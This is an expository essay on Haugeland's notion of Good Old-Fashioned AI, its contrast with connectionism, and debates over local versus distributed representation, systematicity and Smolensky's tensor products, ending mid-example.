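# Haugeland's Good Old-Fashioned AI and Connectionism: Local and Distributed Representation

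## What Haugeland distinguished, and in which texts

In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland (1945–2010) gave the name Good Old-Fashioned AI, or GOFAI, to the theory that thinking, in people or machines, is manipulating symbols by rules. Research based on this theory dominated artificial intelligence for about a quarter of a century. Its main rival, connectionism, builds systems from many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Today's neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, are connectionist systems.

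A symbolic program contains separate items that each stand for something, much as words do. A connectionist network contains many numbers, and it takes investigation to learn whether any of them, alone or together, stand for anything. People often confuse this difference with the one between local representation, in which a system keeps each concept in one place, and distributed representation, in which it spreads each concept over many places. Haugeland's contrast is about symbols and doesn't settle whether a system's representations are local or distributed.

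### Symbols as tokens in a game

Haugeland had worked out what he meant by a symbol system before he named the tradition. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, the introduction to his collection *Mind Design*, began by comparing a formal system to a game in which players move tokens according to rules. He defined such a system by its tokens, its starting position and the moves each position allows.

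Haugeland's first example is peg solitaire. The game starts with a peg in every hole of a cross-shaped board except the middle one, and the only legal move is to jump one peg over its neighbour into an empty hole and remove the peg it jumped. Nothing outside the board affects the game, nor does the colour or weight of the pegs. Each peg is definitely in a hole or definitely out of it, and a player can tell whether a move is legal with a finite number of checks. Haugeland calls a system with these properties digital.

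Because only the form of the position counts, the same game can look very different. Haugeland describes a puzzle with two baskets and thirty-three dominoes, in which the player switches dominoes between baskets in certain groups of three. It looks nothing like solitaire, yet each domino corresponds to a hole on the solitaire board and each switch to a jump. This matters for theories of mind because, if thinking is a formal game, it could be carried out in either neurons or silicon.

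Two complications bring such games closer to thought. Tokens can come in types, and two tokens belong to the same type because the rules treat them alike. Different figurines in a fancy chess set can all be pawns. Tokens can also have parts. An algebraic formula is a token in the game of algebra, built from a small stock of letters and signs, so one rule (cancel a term that appears on both sides) covers an unlimited number of formulas. In these terms, a computer is an automatic formal system, a physical device that makes the moves by itself.

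The tokens have no meaning so far. In logic and mathematics, people assign them meanings from outside and choose rules that lead from true formulas only to other true formulas. Starting from true formulas, a machine that follows such rules will produce only truths, without regard to what the formulas are about. Haugeland's slogan for this was "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He thought it solved an old problem. If reasoning depends on what thoughts mean, it seems that someone in the head must understand them, and that person's thinking then needs explaining too. An automatic formal system with the right rules doesn't need such a person.

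### How a token comes to have a readable meaning

Haugeland used a puzzle to explain what fixes the meaning of a token if its shape does not. In it, a machine prints strings of ordinary numerals and arithmetical signs, such as "=5=1÷". The strings are gibberish when read in the usual way, but one can try assigning other meanings to the fifteen marks, as if the output were in code. Under his first alternative, "1" means equals, "5" means divided by, "÷" means eight and "=" means nine. Under his second, "1" again means equals, but "5" means plus, "÷" means two and "=" means one. Five of the machine's outputs then read as follows.

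| Output | First alternative | Second alternative |
|---|---|---|
| =5=1÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 71÷92× | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| =÷3−1−8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| +1−5940 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 84−1×5= | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

The first alternative produces what look like equations, but all of them are false, while the second produces true equations. There are 15 factorial ways to shuffle the meanings among the marks, about 1.3 trillion, and nearly all of them yield nonsense, so a scheme that makes every line true is rare. Such a scheme also helps predict what the machine will print. Suppose the machine prints "7401" and pauses. The shapes give no clue to what follows, but under the second alternative the fragment reads "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be "×", which means three.

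Haugeland repeated the puzzle in his 1990s essay "What Is Mind Design?", using letters as the marks. Again there are three translations, and only one gives true equations. In both versions, a reader can't see a mark's meaning by looking at it and learns very little from a single output. The marks are readable tokens in the sense that a reader can still recover their meanings from the whole body of outputs, because the marks are separate, each recurs as the same mark, and a fixed assignment of meanings to marks makes sense of all the lines.

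Arithmetic is an easy case because only truth matters there. For anything more like conversation, Haugeland used the looser test that the outputs should "make sense". If a token appears in the system whenever a rabbit runs past, it would be perverse to translate it as a report of a burning giraffe. If someone asks for the capital of Illinois, "Springfield" and "I don't know" are sensible replies, and even the wrong answer "Chicago" makes more sense than an irrelevant truth about sums. He joked that truth-preservation would have to give way to something like "nonasininity-preservation", but he had no general theory of what makes sense, and he counted the problem among the deepest that cognitive science faced.

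### The definition of 1985, and the quarrel over it

The name "Good Old-Fashioned AI" (GOFAI) comes from Haugeland's book *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985). On page 113, he gives two claims that he considers essential to every GOFAI theory. The first is that we deal with things intelligently because we can think about them reasonably, including subconsciously. The second is that our ability to think reasonably amounts to a faculty for internal "automatic" symbol manipulation.

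The second claim is much bolder than the first. Many people would agree that intelligence has something to do with reasoning, but the second claim says that reasoning consists of an internal game with tokens, of the kind the solitaire board illustrates. Both claims are about people as much as machines. A company could sell a useful symbolic program without believing either of them.

The sharpest early objection to that feature came from John McCarthy, a founder of the field and a champion of logic as its method. In *Review of John Haugland's "Artificial Intelligence"* (1987), he called the book excellent but said it had got the "very idea" wrong. He complained that Haugeland treated AI as a branch of biology, the study of how people think, rather than as a branch of computer science, the study of how machines can reach goals with limited information and computing power. Haugeland had left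 out expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules, for instance to make a diagnosis) because they did not claim to model human thought, but McCarthy thought they best showed what the field could and could not do.

He also rejected the thesis that Haugeland attributed to the tradition, that intelligence is computation. GOFAI, he wrote, rests on the theory that computation can produce intelligent behaviour. He left it to psychologists and physiologists to discover how far human intelligence works digitally. Hormones, for example, might influence human decisions in an analog way without undermining symbolic AI.

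McCarthy also complained that the book ignored mathematical logic, and one of his illustrations shows why people wanted symbols. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by adjusting numerical weights on features of a position, such as the number of kings. Books on checkers also contain advice that such weights can't express, for instance that one king can pin two enemy pieces against the edge of the board, which will win the game perhaps thirty moves later. McCarthy wanted a program that people could tell this without knowing how the program worked inside. Otherwise, he said, teaching it would resemble "education by brain surgery". The example is also a problem for using GOFAI as the name of a period, since Samuel's program was already learning numerical weights in the 1950s.

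Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, attacked the label itself in a 2015 paper, "GOFAI Considered Harmful (And Mythical)". He found Haugeland's description incoherent and called GOFAI a myth.

The label fails as a description of everything AI researchers did before the 1980s, for the reasons McCarthy gives in his review. But Haugeland did not invent the thesis. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the best-known early programs, had proposed in 1976 that a physical symbol system is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligent action. That is close to Haugeland's second claim, and if symbols are necessary for intelligence, then people must use them too. McCarthy held only the weaker half, that symbols suffice. So leading practitioners did hold the view, though others built symbolic programs without it. Haugeland also insisted, in a passage McCarthy copied into his notes,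 that the thesis "actually says something about the world that could be false". McCarthy replied that it was more like an open conjecture in mathematics.

The label has stuck. In *GOFAI*, a chapter of a Cambridge handbook, Boden (2014) treats it as the ordinary name for classical symbolic AI and warns against using "AI" to mean GOFAI alone. Boden also separates technological AI, which aims at useful systems, from psychological AI, which aims at theories of mind. This distinction partly explains the quarrel, since Haugeland was writing about psychological AI, while McCarthy was defending a science that did not need to be psychological. It is safest to use the label for a thesis about symbols and intelligence, which a given researcher or program may or may not support.

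### Units, weights and activations

A connectionist network has units, also called artificial neurons, instead of movable tokens. While the network processes an input, each unit holds a single number, its activation. Each connection between units has a weight, a lasting number that sets how strongly one unit raises or lowers another's activation.

A unit computes its activation in a few steps. It multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the results together with a constant of its own, and puts the sum through a simple function. In symbols,

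a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x's are the incoming activations, the w's the weights, b the constant and f the function. A common choice for f leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit receives activations of 0.5 and 2 over connections with weights 3 and −0.5, and its constant is zero. The sum is 1.5 − 1, so its activation is 0.5. If the second weight were −1, the sum would be −0.5 and the unit would fall silent.

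The weights are set by a training procedure, not by hand. The procedure shows the network an example, compares the output with the one the designers wanted, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many repetitions the weights settle, and they then normally stay fixed while the network is in use, although the activations change with every input.

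A language model is a large network of this kind, trained at first to predict how pieces of text continue. Software cuts the text into words or fragments of words and turns each fragment into a list of numbers. Successive layers of units transform these numbers, and the last layer gives a score to every fragment that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Engineers call the fragments tokens, and they are also tokens in Haugeland's sense, since each is definitely one item from a finite set. A language model's input and output are therefore symbols. Haugeland's contrast applies to the activations and weights between them.

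### The contrast with connectionism

Writers who cite the 1985 book for the opposition between GOFAI and connectionism have the date wrong. The two claims on page 113 are about thinking and symbols, and they do not mention networks. Haugeland did have connectionism in view when he chose the name, or so he recalled two decades later. In Costas Pagondiotis's interview with him, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), he said that by the mid-1980s the dominance of the symbolic approach "had begun to wane", and that this was the point of the phrase "good old-fashioned". The newcomers he singled out were "PDP" or connectionist systems. (PDP, for parallel distributed processing, was the name under which much of the connectionist work of that decade went.)

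Haugeland worked out the contrast in "What Is Mind Design?", which he wrote in 1996 for his collection *Mind Design II* (1997), a revised and enlarged edition of *Mind Design*. *Mind Design III* (2023), with an introduction by Carl Craver and Colin Klein, reprints the essay as its second chapter. The essay introduces the label new-fangled AI, or NFAI, for scientific approaches to mind design other than GOFAI. Connectionism is the most prominent of these approaches.

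The essay contrasts rule-governed tokens with pattern processing that is not formal. In solitaire, a peg that is half in a hole is a mishap that the rules don't cover. But a network that recognises faces has to handle varying degrees of shadow, tilt and age, for which nobody has listed the legal cases. Its weights allow a new photograph to produce activations roughly like those that earlier photographs of the same person produced, and the output is much the same. One can train such a network without being able to state what all the pictures have in common.

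In 1981, Haugeland argued that one physical object can be several different machines at once, at different levels of description, and that the level that matters may have nothing to do with bits or numbers. This suggests an answer to the objection that a network follows rules too, since it multiplies and adds and usually runs on an ordinary digital computer, which is an automatic formal system. At the level of multiplication and addition, the computer manipulates tokens that stand for weights and activations. According to GOFAI, there are tokens and rules at a different level, where the system deals with boxes, promises and faces, and the tokens stand for those things.

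Haugeland told Pagondiotis that the moon could be said to follow a rule for going round the earth, but that this is of no interest because the same could be said of every physical object. The interesting case is a system that takes in an explicit rule, written in some code, and behaves accordingly. A network running on a computer obeys explicit rules for arithmetic in this sense, but it need not contain any explicit rule about faces. However, if one machine can run on top of another, a network might, after training, turn out to run something like a symbol system. The description of its units does not rule this out, so someone would have to examine the trained network to find out.

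The essay also distinguishes semantic from intentional interpretation. In semantic interpretation, an observer assigns meanings to tokens, as in the puzzle with the fifteen marks. In intentional interpretation, the observer starts from what the whole system does and attributes to it beliefs, goals or knowledge that make its behaviour reasonable. For example, someone who sees a neighbour glance at the sky and go back for an umbrella concludes that he expects rain, without needing to see inside his head.

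According to GOFAI, a system that behaves as if it believed something does so because it contains symbols that express the belief and operates on them. Haugeland required that the system really reach its answers through such steps. With a network, we can have good grounds for ascribing a belief without having identified any such symbols. Suppose a language model names Springfield whenever anyone asks for the capital of Illinois, and uses the fact correctly in planning a journey. That is good evidence that it knows the capital, in the sense that intentional interpretation allows. It doesn't show which weights or activations carry the fact, or whether any separable item inside the model means "Springfield". The marks in the puzzle were already separated and ready to translate, but nobody has divided the inside of a network into units like that.

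By 2006 Haugeland thought that the symbolic programme had collapsed, and he gave Pagondiotis two reasons. One was relevance. To translate "The box was in the pen", a system has to work out that the pen is a playpen, which requires picking out size as the relevant fact from everything it has stored about boxes and pens. If it tries combinations of facts one after another, the number of combinations grows too fast to search.

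Haugeland had quantified the same difficulty in chess. An average position has between 30 and 35 legal moves, so looking five full moves ahead means considering about a quadrillion possibilities. A program that could narrow each choice to three relevant moves would face only 59,049, but nobody had an infallible way of telling which three. His other reason, which he considered the more telling failure, was that GOFAI had neglected perception and bodily skill. He did not claim to have proved that symbols could never work. Current language models routinely handle sentences like the one about the pen, though nobody wrote them a rule about the size of boxes. This fits his suspicion that the symbolic route was the wrong one, but it does not establish that the models have no symbols inside.

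### Why "local or distributed" is a further question

The contrast between symbols and networks is not the same as the contrast between local and distributed representation, because symbols can also be distributed. Computers commonly store letters in a code in which "A" is 1000001 and "C" is 1000011. Each letter is a pattern over seven bits, and each bit takes part in the patterns for many letters. This is a distributed representation by the usual definition, even though letters in a computer are among the clearest examples of rule-governed symbols.

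The opposite combination, local representation in a connectionist system, is just as common. The last layer of a language model typically has one unit for each fragment of text that could come next. This is a local representation, but the model belongs on the connectionist side of Haugeland's line. We therefore can't tell whether a network is a symbol system by checking whether it has a unit that responds to one concept. Haugeland took up distributed representation as a topic in its own right in his 1991 paper "Representational Genera".

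## What "local" and "distributed" mean

### A relation between items and units

Most later writers start from the definitions in Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart's *Distributed Representations* (1986). In a local representation, each item has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each item is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many items. A representation must meet both conditions to be distributed in this sense. If ten units respond only to a person's grandmother, they meet the first condition but not the second, because none of them helps represent anything else.

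Whether a code is local also depends on which items we ask about. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton describes distribution as a many-to-many relation between two kinds of thing, such as concepts and neurons. He compares calling a code distributed to calling an object "moving", since both make sense only relative to something else.

Plaut and McClelland (2010), in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, describe a model of reading in which one layer has a unit for each letter in each position, and the layer above has a unit for each word. The word "time" turns on four letter units, each of which also responds to other words. So the letter layer is local with respect to letters and distributed with respect to words. *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* (2000) claims that almost all representations have both local and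 distributed aspects.

The number of active units also doesn't determine whether a representation is local or distributed. In the same model, each word has its own unit, but several word units can be active at once. For example, "blur" strongly activates its own unit and weakly activates the unit for "blue", which shares its first three letters.

### What eight units can hold

Suppose a network has eight units, each either on or off. A local code can represent eight items, one per unit. If each item instead has its own pattern with exactly four units on, the network can represent (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 70 items. If any pattern is allowed, including the one with every unit off, it can represent 2⁸ = 256.

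As the capacity grows, we learn less from finding a single unit on. In the local code, one active unit identifies the item. In the code with four units on, each unit is on for 35 of the 70 items, so finding it on rules out only half of them. We still learn more from the whole pattern, because each unit carries more information on average when it is on about half the time. Hinton and his co-authors calculate this information as −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability that the unit is on. For eight equally common items in a local code, p is one eighth and each unit carries about 0.54 bits. When p is one half, each unit carries one bit.

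The larger capacities hold only for one item at a time. A local code can represent any set of its eight items at once by turning on all their units. Suppose the code with four units on per item has to represent two items together, one using units 1 to 4 and the other using units 5 to 8. All eight units come on, but 34 other pairs of items would produce the same pattern.

Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, thinks people use "distributed" for two competing strategies. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates them with four shapes in four colours. A local code needs sixteen units, one for each combination. The strategy Olah calls composition uses eight units, one for each shape and one for each colour, so a red square turns on two of them. The strategy he calls maximal superposition uses only four units and gives each coloured shape a different one of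 the sixteen possible on-off patterns.

With composition, the unit for red represents red whatever the shape, so a later unit can respond to everything red using that unit's output alone. In the four-unit code, no unit represents red, and a weighted sum of the units generally can't pick out the red things. People often credit distributed codes both with generalising well and with holding more items than there are units. Olah points out that the generalisation comes from composition and the extra capacity from superposition, and that a network has to trade one off against the other.

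Composition raises the binding problem, because the code represents which properties are present but not which belong together. If a yellow triangle and a blue circle appear together, the units for yellow, blue, triangle and circle all turn on. A blue triangle and a yellow circle would turn on the same four units.

### Coarse coding and its cost

Coarse coding is a distributed code for things that vary continuously, such as the position of a dot on a screen. A local code would divide the screen into small zones and give each a unit, so halving the width of the zones would take four times as many units. In coarse coding, each unit covers a large zone and the zones overlap. One active unit gives only a rough position, but the dot must lie where the zones of all the active units overlap, and that area can be small.

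Hinton's lecture gives an example of how coarse zones can reduce the number of units needed. Suppose the fine zones form a grid of 900 squares. Three coarse grids, with squares three times as wide and each grid slightly shifted, can pick out the same positions. Each coarse square covers nine fine ones, so each coarse grid needs about 100 units, and all three need about 300 instead of 900.

The 1986 chapter derives a general rule for accuracy, which it measures by how often the code changes as the dot moves a fixed distance. The code changes whenever the dot crosses the boundary of a zone, and the dot's path crosses every circular zone whose centre lies within one radius of it. On a flat surface, the number of crossings is therefore proportional to n × r, where n is the number of zones and r is their radius. In k dimensions, it is proportional to n × rᵏ⁻¹, so larger zones don't improve accuracy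 in one dimension. Describing the position and orientation of an edge in three-dimensional space can take six dimensions, and doubling the radius then makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate.

Coarse coding has a drawback when several items are present at once. If two dots fall within the same large zones, the active units no longer show where each dot is, or even that there are two. Coarse coding therefore locates a single item more accurately but has lower resolution, the ability to tell close neighbours apart. As a rule of thumb, the chapter recommends zones about as wide as the usual distance between items that are present together.

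Overlap also makes it hard to give similar items very different effects, because they activate many of the same units. This is often useful. If a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns and learns that chimpanzees like onions, the changed weights also lead it to predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, the changes cancel on the units that all apes share, and the units that distinguish chimpanzees remain associated with liking onions. In a local code, the chimpanzee unit has its own connections, so the network needs an extra mechanism to generalise.

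### Superposition and equipotentiality

Tim van Gelder, Haugeland's doctoral student, thought that distribution essentially meant that a single state represents many contents at once. He called this sharing "superposition" in his dissertation, *Distributed Representation* (1989).

Spreading and sharing can each occur without the other. The ten grandmother units spread one content over several places, but none of them is shared with another content. A single unit that responds to both cats and cars is shared, but neither content is spread out. The 1986 definition requires both properties, while van Gelder's requires sharing.

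The seven-bit code that computers use for letters is distributed under the 1986 definition. It is not distributed if a single state must represent many things at once, because bits that represent "A" represent nothing else at that moment. A network's weights meet this stricter requirement, since one set of weights can store many associations. Interpretability researchers now use "superposition" more narrowly, to mean storing more features than a network has dimensions.

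Van Gelder's encyclopedia entry, *Distributed vs. local representation*, also lists equipotentiality, the property that each part of a representation carries the whole. The standard example is a hologram, because a fragment still shows the entire scene, though less sharply. Feldman's *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986) described the traditional proposals about memory in the brain as two extremes, one neuron per concept or a "fully distributed, holographic" store. Many distributed codes fall between these extremes. The parts of the letter code, for example, do not each carry the whole, because "A" (1000001) and "C" (1000011) become indistinguishable if the code loses its sixth bit.

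### Activations and weights

A network represents things in its current activations and stores what it has learned in its weights. Either can be distributed. In the kind of memory that Hinton and his co-authors describe, a pattern exists only while it is active, but the weights let the network recreate it from a partial cue. Each weight helps store many patterns, so no memory has a separate location.

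Distributed activations are poor evidence that the knowledge in the weights is distributed. In the reading model, the word "time" produces a distributed pattern over the letter units, but only the connections of the unit for "time" encode the knowledge that those letters make a word. Plaut and McClelland point out that if someone removes that unit, the model can no longer recognize "time" as a word, even though the letters are still there.

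The 1986 chapter compares two networks that map a word's spelling to its meaning. In the first, the spelling of "cat" turns on a unit for "cat", which turns on the features of its meaning. In the second, each middle unit responds to a set of words, for instance all four-letter words with a certain first letter. Each active unit sends input to every feature of every word in its set, and a feature comes on only if all the active units support it.

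The correct features always pass this test, but a wrong one can pass by chance. The probability of this is

[1 − (1 − p)ʷ⁻¹]ᵘ,

where p is the proportion of words that have the feature, w the number of words in each set and u the number of middle units that the word turns on. If one word in a hundred has the feature, each set has ten words and five units are on, the probability is about five in a million. If one word in ten has it, the probability rises to almost 9 percent. So shared units can link spellings to unrelated meanings quite reliably, provided that each meaning uses only a small fraction of the features.

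Hinton and his co-authors also trained a small network of the second kind on twenty words with randomly chosen meanings, and it answered correctly 99.9 percent of the time. Adding random noise to the weights then cut its accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 percent on a version of the test that gave it less time. When they retrained it on most of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out, even though the words' meanings were unrelated. The noise had damaged weights that all the words used, so repairing them for some words helped the rest. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way.

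### Local in one basis, distributed in another

So far we have treated units as places where a content is or isn't located. But we can also treat the activations of two units as a point on a plane, with one axis for each unit. Suppose (1, 0) represents cat and (0, 1) represents dog. This code is local because the first unit stands for cat and the second for dog.

Now rotate both points by 45 degrees about the origin. To two decimal places, cat becomes (0.71, 0.71) and dog becomes (−0.71, 0.71). Each concept is now spread over both units, and each unit takes part in both concepts, so by the 1986 definition the code has become distributed. Yet the two points are as far apart as before, and two weighted sums recover the original values:

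cat = 0.71a + 0.71b

dog = −0.71a + 0.71b

Here a and b are the activations of the two units. For the rotated cat point, the first sum is 1 and the second is 0, and for dog the results are reversed. The rotation changes which axes line up with the concepts but keeps the information the same. Olah calls this a trivial kind of distribution, so he leaves it out of his comparison.

The units' axes can still matter, because a network usually applies a function to each unit separately. One common function turns negative numbers into zero. It would change the rotated dog from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and both sums would then give about 0.5, but it would leave the original code unchanged. Training may therefore favor lining concepts up with units, though only tests on trained networks can show whether this happens.

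Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, distinguishes the problem of an unknown basis from the problem of overcrowding. In the cat and dog example, the basis is unknown, but the right rotation recovers the local code. Overcrowding occurs when a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

### Symbolic or connectionist, local or distributed

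The two distinctions give four combinations.

| | Local | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | A semantic network with one node for each concept | Disputed. The seven-bit letter code fits the 1986 definition but not van Gelder's stricter one |
| Connectionist | A reading model with one unit for each word | A network in which each middle unit responds to a set of words |

A semantic network stores knowledge as nodes for concepts and labelled links between them, so a link marked "likes" might run from "chimpanzee" to "onions". Hinton and his co-authors thought it more useful to see distributed representations as one way of implementing such schemes in parallel hardware, and they warned against treating them as an alternative. They added that this implementation brings abilities, such as automatic generalisation, that one would not expect from the abstract scheme. They also doubted that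 a distributed code could be cleanly separated from a local one in which activity spreads to the units for similar concepts, because many units become active in both.

Van Gelder disagreed, arguing in his dissertation that distributed schemes are essentially incompatible with symbolic ones. *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* (1990) disputed the common assumption that distribution is merely a matter of implementation. His definition makes the conclusion easier to understand, since a state that carries many contents at once is unlike a token that stands for one thing. But a network can store many facts in the same weights and still produce separate symbols one after another, as a language model does when it writes. The incompatibility, if there is one, holds within a single level of description and doesn't prevent a distributed system from implementing a symbolic one.

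In *Local versus Distributed Representations*, a section of *Mind, Body, World* (2013), the psychologist Michael Dawson argued that no common meaning of "distributed" separates connectionist theories from symbolic ones. Symbolic theorists accept mental images, which extend over many places. They also explain reasoning with Venn diagrams, which use overlapping regions to locate an item, much as coarse coding does. And they define concepts by lists of features, where the same feature appears in the lists for many concepts. Dawson counts this as superposition, but the example is weaker under van Gelder's strict definition, because sharing a feature does not make one state represent all those concepts at once. His other examples are enough to show that spreading and overlap are not unique to networks.

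### Haugeland's representational genera

In "Representational Genera" (1991), Haugeland asked whether distributed representation is a basic kind of representation, or genus, alongside sentences and pictures. He thought that different genera represent different things, as Roth explains in *Haugeland on Representational Genera*. On the usual view, by contrast, a sentence about a dog and a picture of the dog can have the same content and differ only in how they convey it.

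Haugeland compared the sentence "the Earth is round" with a silhouette of the Earth against a bright background. The sentence picks out an object and attributes a property to it. The silhouette represents a pattern of light and dark from some point of view, without identifying any object. If the Earth were transparent, the sentence could still be true, but the Earth would not produce that silhouette. By "content" Haugeland meant whatever a representation represents, as it represents it to be, so the sentence and the silhouette have different contents.

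This would explain why turning a picture into a description requires knowledge of the world. A photograph of a crime scene contains a pattern of light, and a detective has to know what knives and blood look like to say what is there. Haugeland distinguished turning a picture into a description from recording. We can recover the words from a photograph of a written page, but the photograph represents marks on paper, not the events the words describe.

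One objection is that the difference is one of format after all. In the discussion below Roth's post, one reader proposed a continuum based on how much of a thing's properties a representation preserves. A full-scale model reproduces nearly all of them, a photograph loses the third dimension, a drawing may reduce a nose to a dot, and an underground map keeps only a few spatial relations. A sentence lies at the far end. On this view, a picture is hard to translate into a single sentence because it always contains too much information. Another reader suggested that the answer depends on what "content" means, since a sentence and a picture may refer to the same object but present it differently.

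A digital photograph strengthens the objection. A program can write one sentence for each point in it, giving the point's brightness and colour, and a second program can rebuild the photograph from the sentences. Neither program requires knowledge of the world. Roth answered a similar suggestion by saying that we can say true things about a photograph's content without representing that content ourselves. That is hard to accept here, because the sentences leave nothing out. Haugeland's claim about translation therefore seems too strong if it covers all sentences and pictures. It holds better for the step from the brightness values to "the Earth is round", which requires knowledge of what things look like.

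The same test casts doubt on the idea that spreading a content over many units creates a new genus. Two weighted sums turned the distributed code for cat and dog back into the local one, and a simple table can turn the seven-bit letter code into a code with one unit per letter. Neither conversion requires knowledge of animals or language. If distributed representation is a genus in Haugeland's sense, it must be because it represents something that sentences and pictures do not. Van Gelder took this possibility seriously in his encyclopedia entry, citing Haugeland's essay and allowing that definitions based on how items correspond to units might be misguided.

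## Philosophical arguments: do distributed representations have parts?

So far we have mostly considered codes for single things, such as letters and animals. Thoughts are more like sentences, which have parts. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" both contain the word "John". From the late 1980s, philosophers argued over whether a pattern of activity in a network can have parts in this sense, and whether a network could think without such parts.

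### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that the mind is not a connectionist network. They defined the symbolic approach, which they called Classical, by two claims. One is that some mental representations have other representations as parts, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. The other is that mental processes respond to this arrangement. A machine that stored sentences but ignored their structure when processing them would therefore not be Classical.

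They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from "A and B". The Classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. Here "A" is literally a part of "A and B", and the same rule works for "C and D" or for longer expressions of that form. The connectionist machine has one node for "A and B" and another for "A", and the first excites the second through a connection. Neither node is part of the other. The words "A and B" appear only as a label on the diagram, and changing the labels would not change how the machine runs.

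Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. A network either lacks such parts or has them because it implements a symbol system.
4. In the first case it can't explain why thought is systematic. In the second it is not a rival to the symbolic theory.

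For the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn contrasted knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist can learn to say that Granny's cat is on Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but a native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected animals to be systematic too. They bet that nobody would find a creature that could learn to pick the picture where a square is larger than a triangle but could not learn to pick the one where the triangle is larger.

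An older argument for symbols assumed that people can in principle understand endlessly many sentences. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted this, because people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". The argument from systematicity doesn't assume this unlimited ability, so it is harder to avoid.

The second step uses an explanation from grammar. Suppose "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and "loves" is a verb that goes between two noun phrases. Then a grammar that allows "John loves the girl" also allows "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". The words must also mean the same in each sentence. Idioms are exceptions that support this point, because knowing what "kicked" and "bucket" usually mean doesn't help someone understand "kicked the bucket".

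This explanation depends on more than symbols, however. A programmer could write a working symbol system in which "John" may come only before the verb. Symbols make systematic thought possible, but it becomes inevitable when we also assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to one category. Fodor and Pylyshyn supported this assumption with evidence that children never treat noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects, but the assumption doesn't follow from having symbols. A connectionist might fairly ask to add a similar assumption about how a network learns.

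Distribution matters for the third step because the many units of a distributed representation might seem to be its parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that they are the wrong kind of parts. If fifty neurons together represent a thought and none of them represents anything alone, the representation has no meaningful parts, however large an area it takes up.

Some connectionists proposed units with meanings of their own, so that the pattern for "cup" includes a unit for having a handle. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this still wasn't enough to give the representation parts, since a definition is not part of the word it defines. "Bachelor" means "unmarried man", but the phrase "unmarried man" is not part of the word "bachelor".

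Suppose, then, that a network has units for "John as subject", "loves" and "Mary as object". It can represent that John loves Mary. But if it has to represent at the same time that Bill hates Sally, it turns on six units, and the same six would represent that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary, which is the binding problem again. More specific units, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need about as many units as there are sentences. The units for John as subject and John as object would also have nothing in common, so it would remain unexplained why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.

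Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could have real parts by implementing a symbol system, since connectionists had pointed out that networks can carry out the operations of an ordinary computer. But in that case, they said, the symbolic theory would describe the thinking, and connectionism would describe only how the symbol system is implemented. *Systematicity redux* presents this choice as a dilemma for any connectionist theory of the mind.

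### Tensor products

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with a pattern that is distributed and still has a structure like a sentence's. His method, the tensor product, treats a sentence as a set of roles, such as agent and patient, with a filler in each. The agent is the one who loves and the patient is the one loved. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. (The verb would need a third role, which we can leave out to keep the lists short.)

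Let John be (1, 1), Mary (1, −1), the agent role (0.6, 0.8) and the patient role (0.8, −0.6). To put John in the agent role, the network multiplies each number for John by each number for the agent role, which gives four products in two rows. It does the same for Mary and the patient role, then adds the two results.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as agent | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 |
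| Mary as patient | 0.8, −0.6 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| Sum | 1.4, 0.2 | −0.2, 1.4 |

The sum, held as the activations of four units, represents "John loves Mary". To find out who the agent is, multiply each row by the numbers for the agent role and add:

1.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 1

−0.2 × 0.6 + 1.4 × 0.8 = 1

The answer is (1, 1), the vector for John. The same steps with the patient role give (1, −1), the vector for Mary. But no unit stands for John, and removing Mary from the sentence changes all four activations.

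"Mary loves John" has the rows (1.4, 0.2) and (0.2, −1.4), so the code distinguishes two sentences with the same people and roles. The calculations recover each person exactly because the two role lists are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products gives zero. If the patient role were (1, 0) instead, the agent calculation for "John loves Mary" would return (1.6, 0.4), which is John plus six tenths of Mary. A different multiplier, (0, 1.25), would still recover John exactly, but the network would need to use that multiplier.

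A network can also change the structure without taking it apart. Let a layer of connections turn each row (x, y) into

(0.96x + 0.28y, 0.28x − 0.96y).

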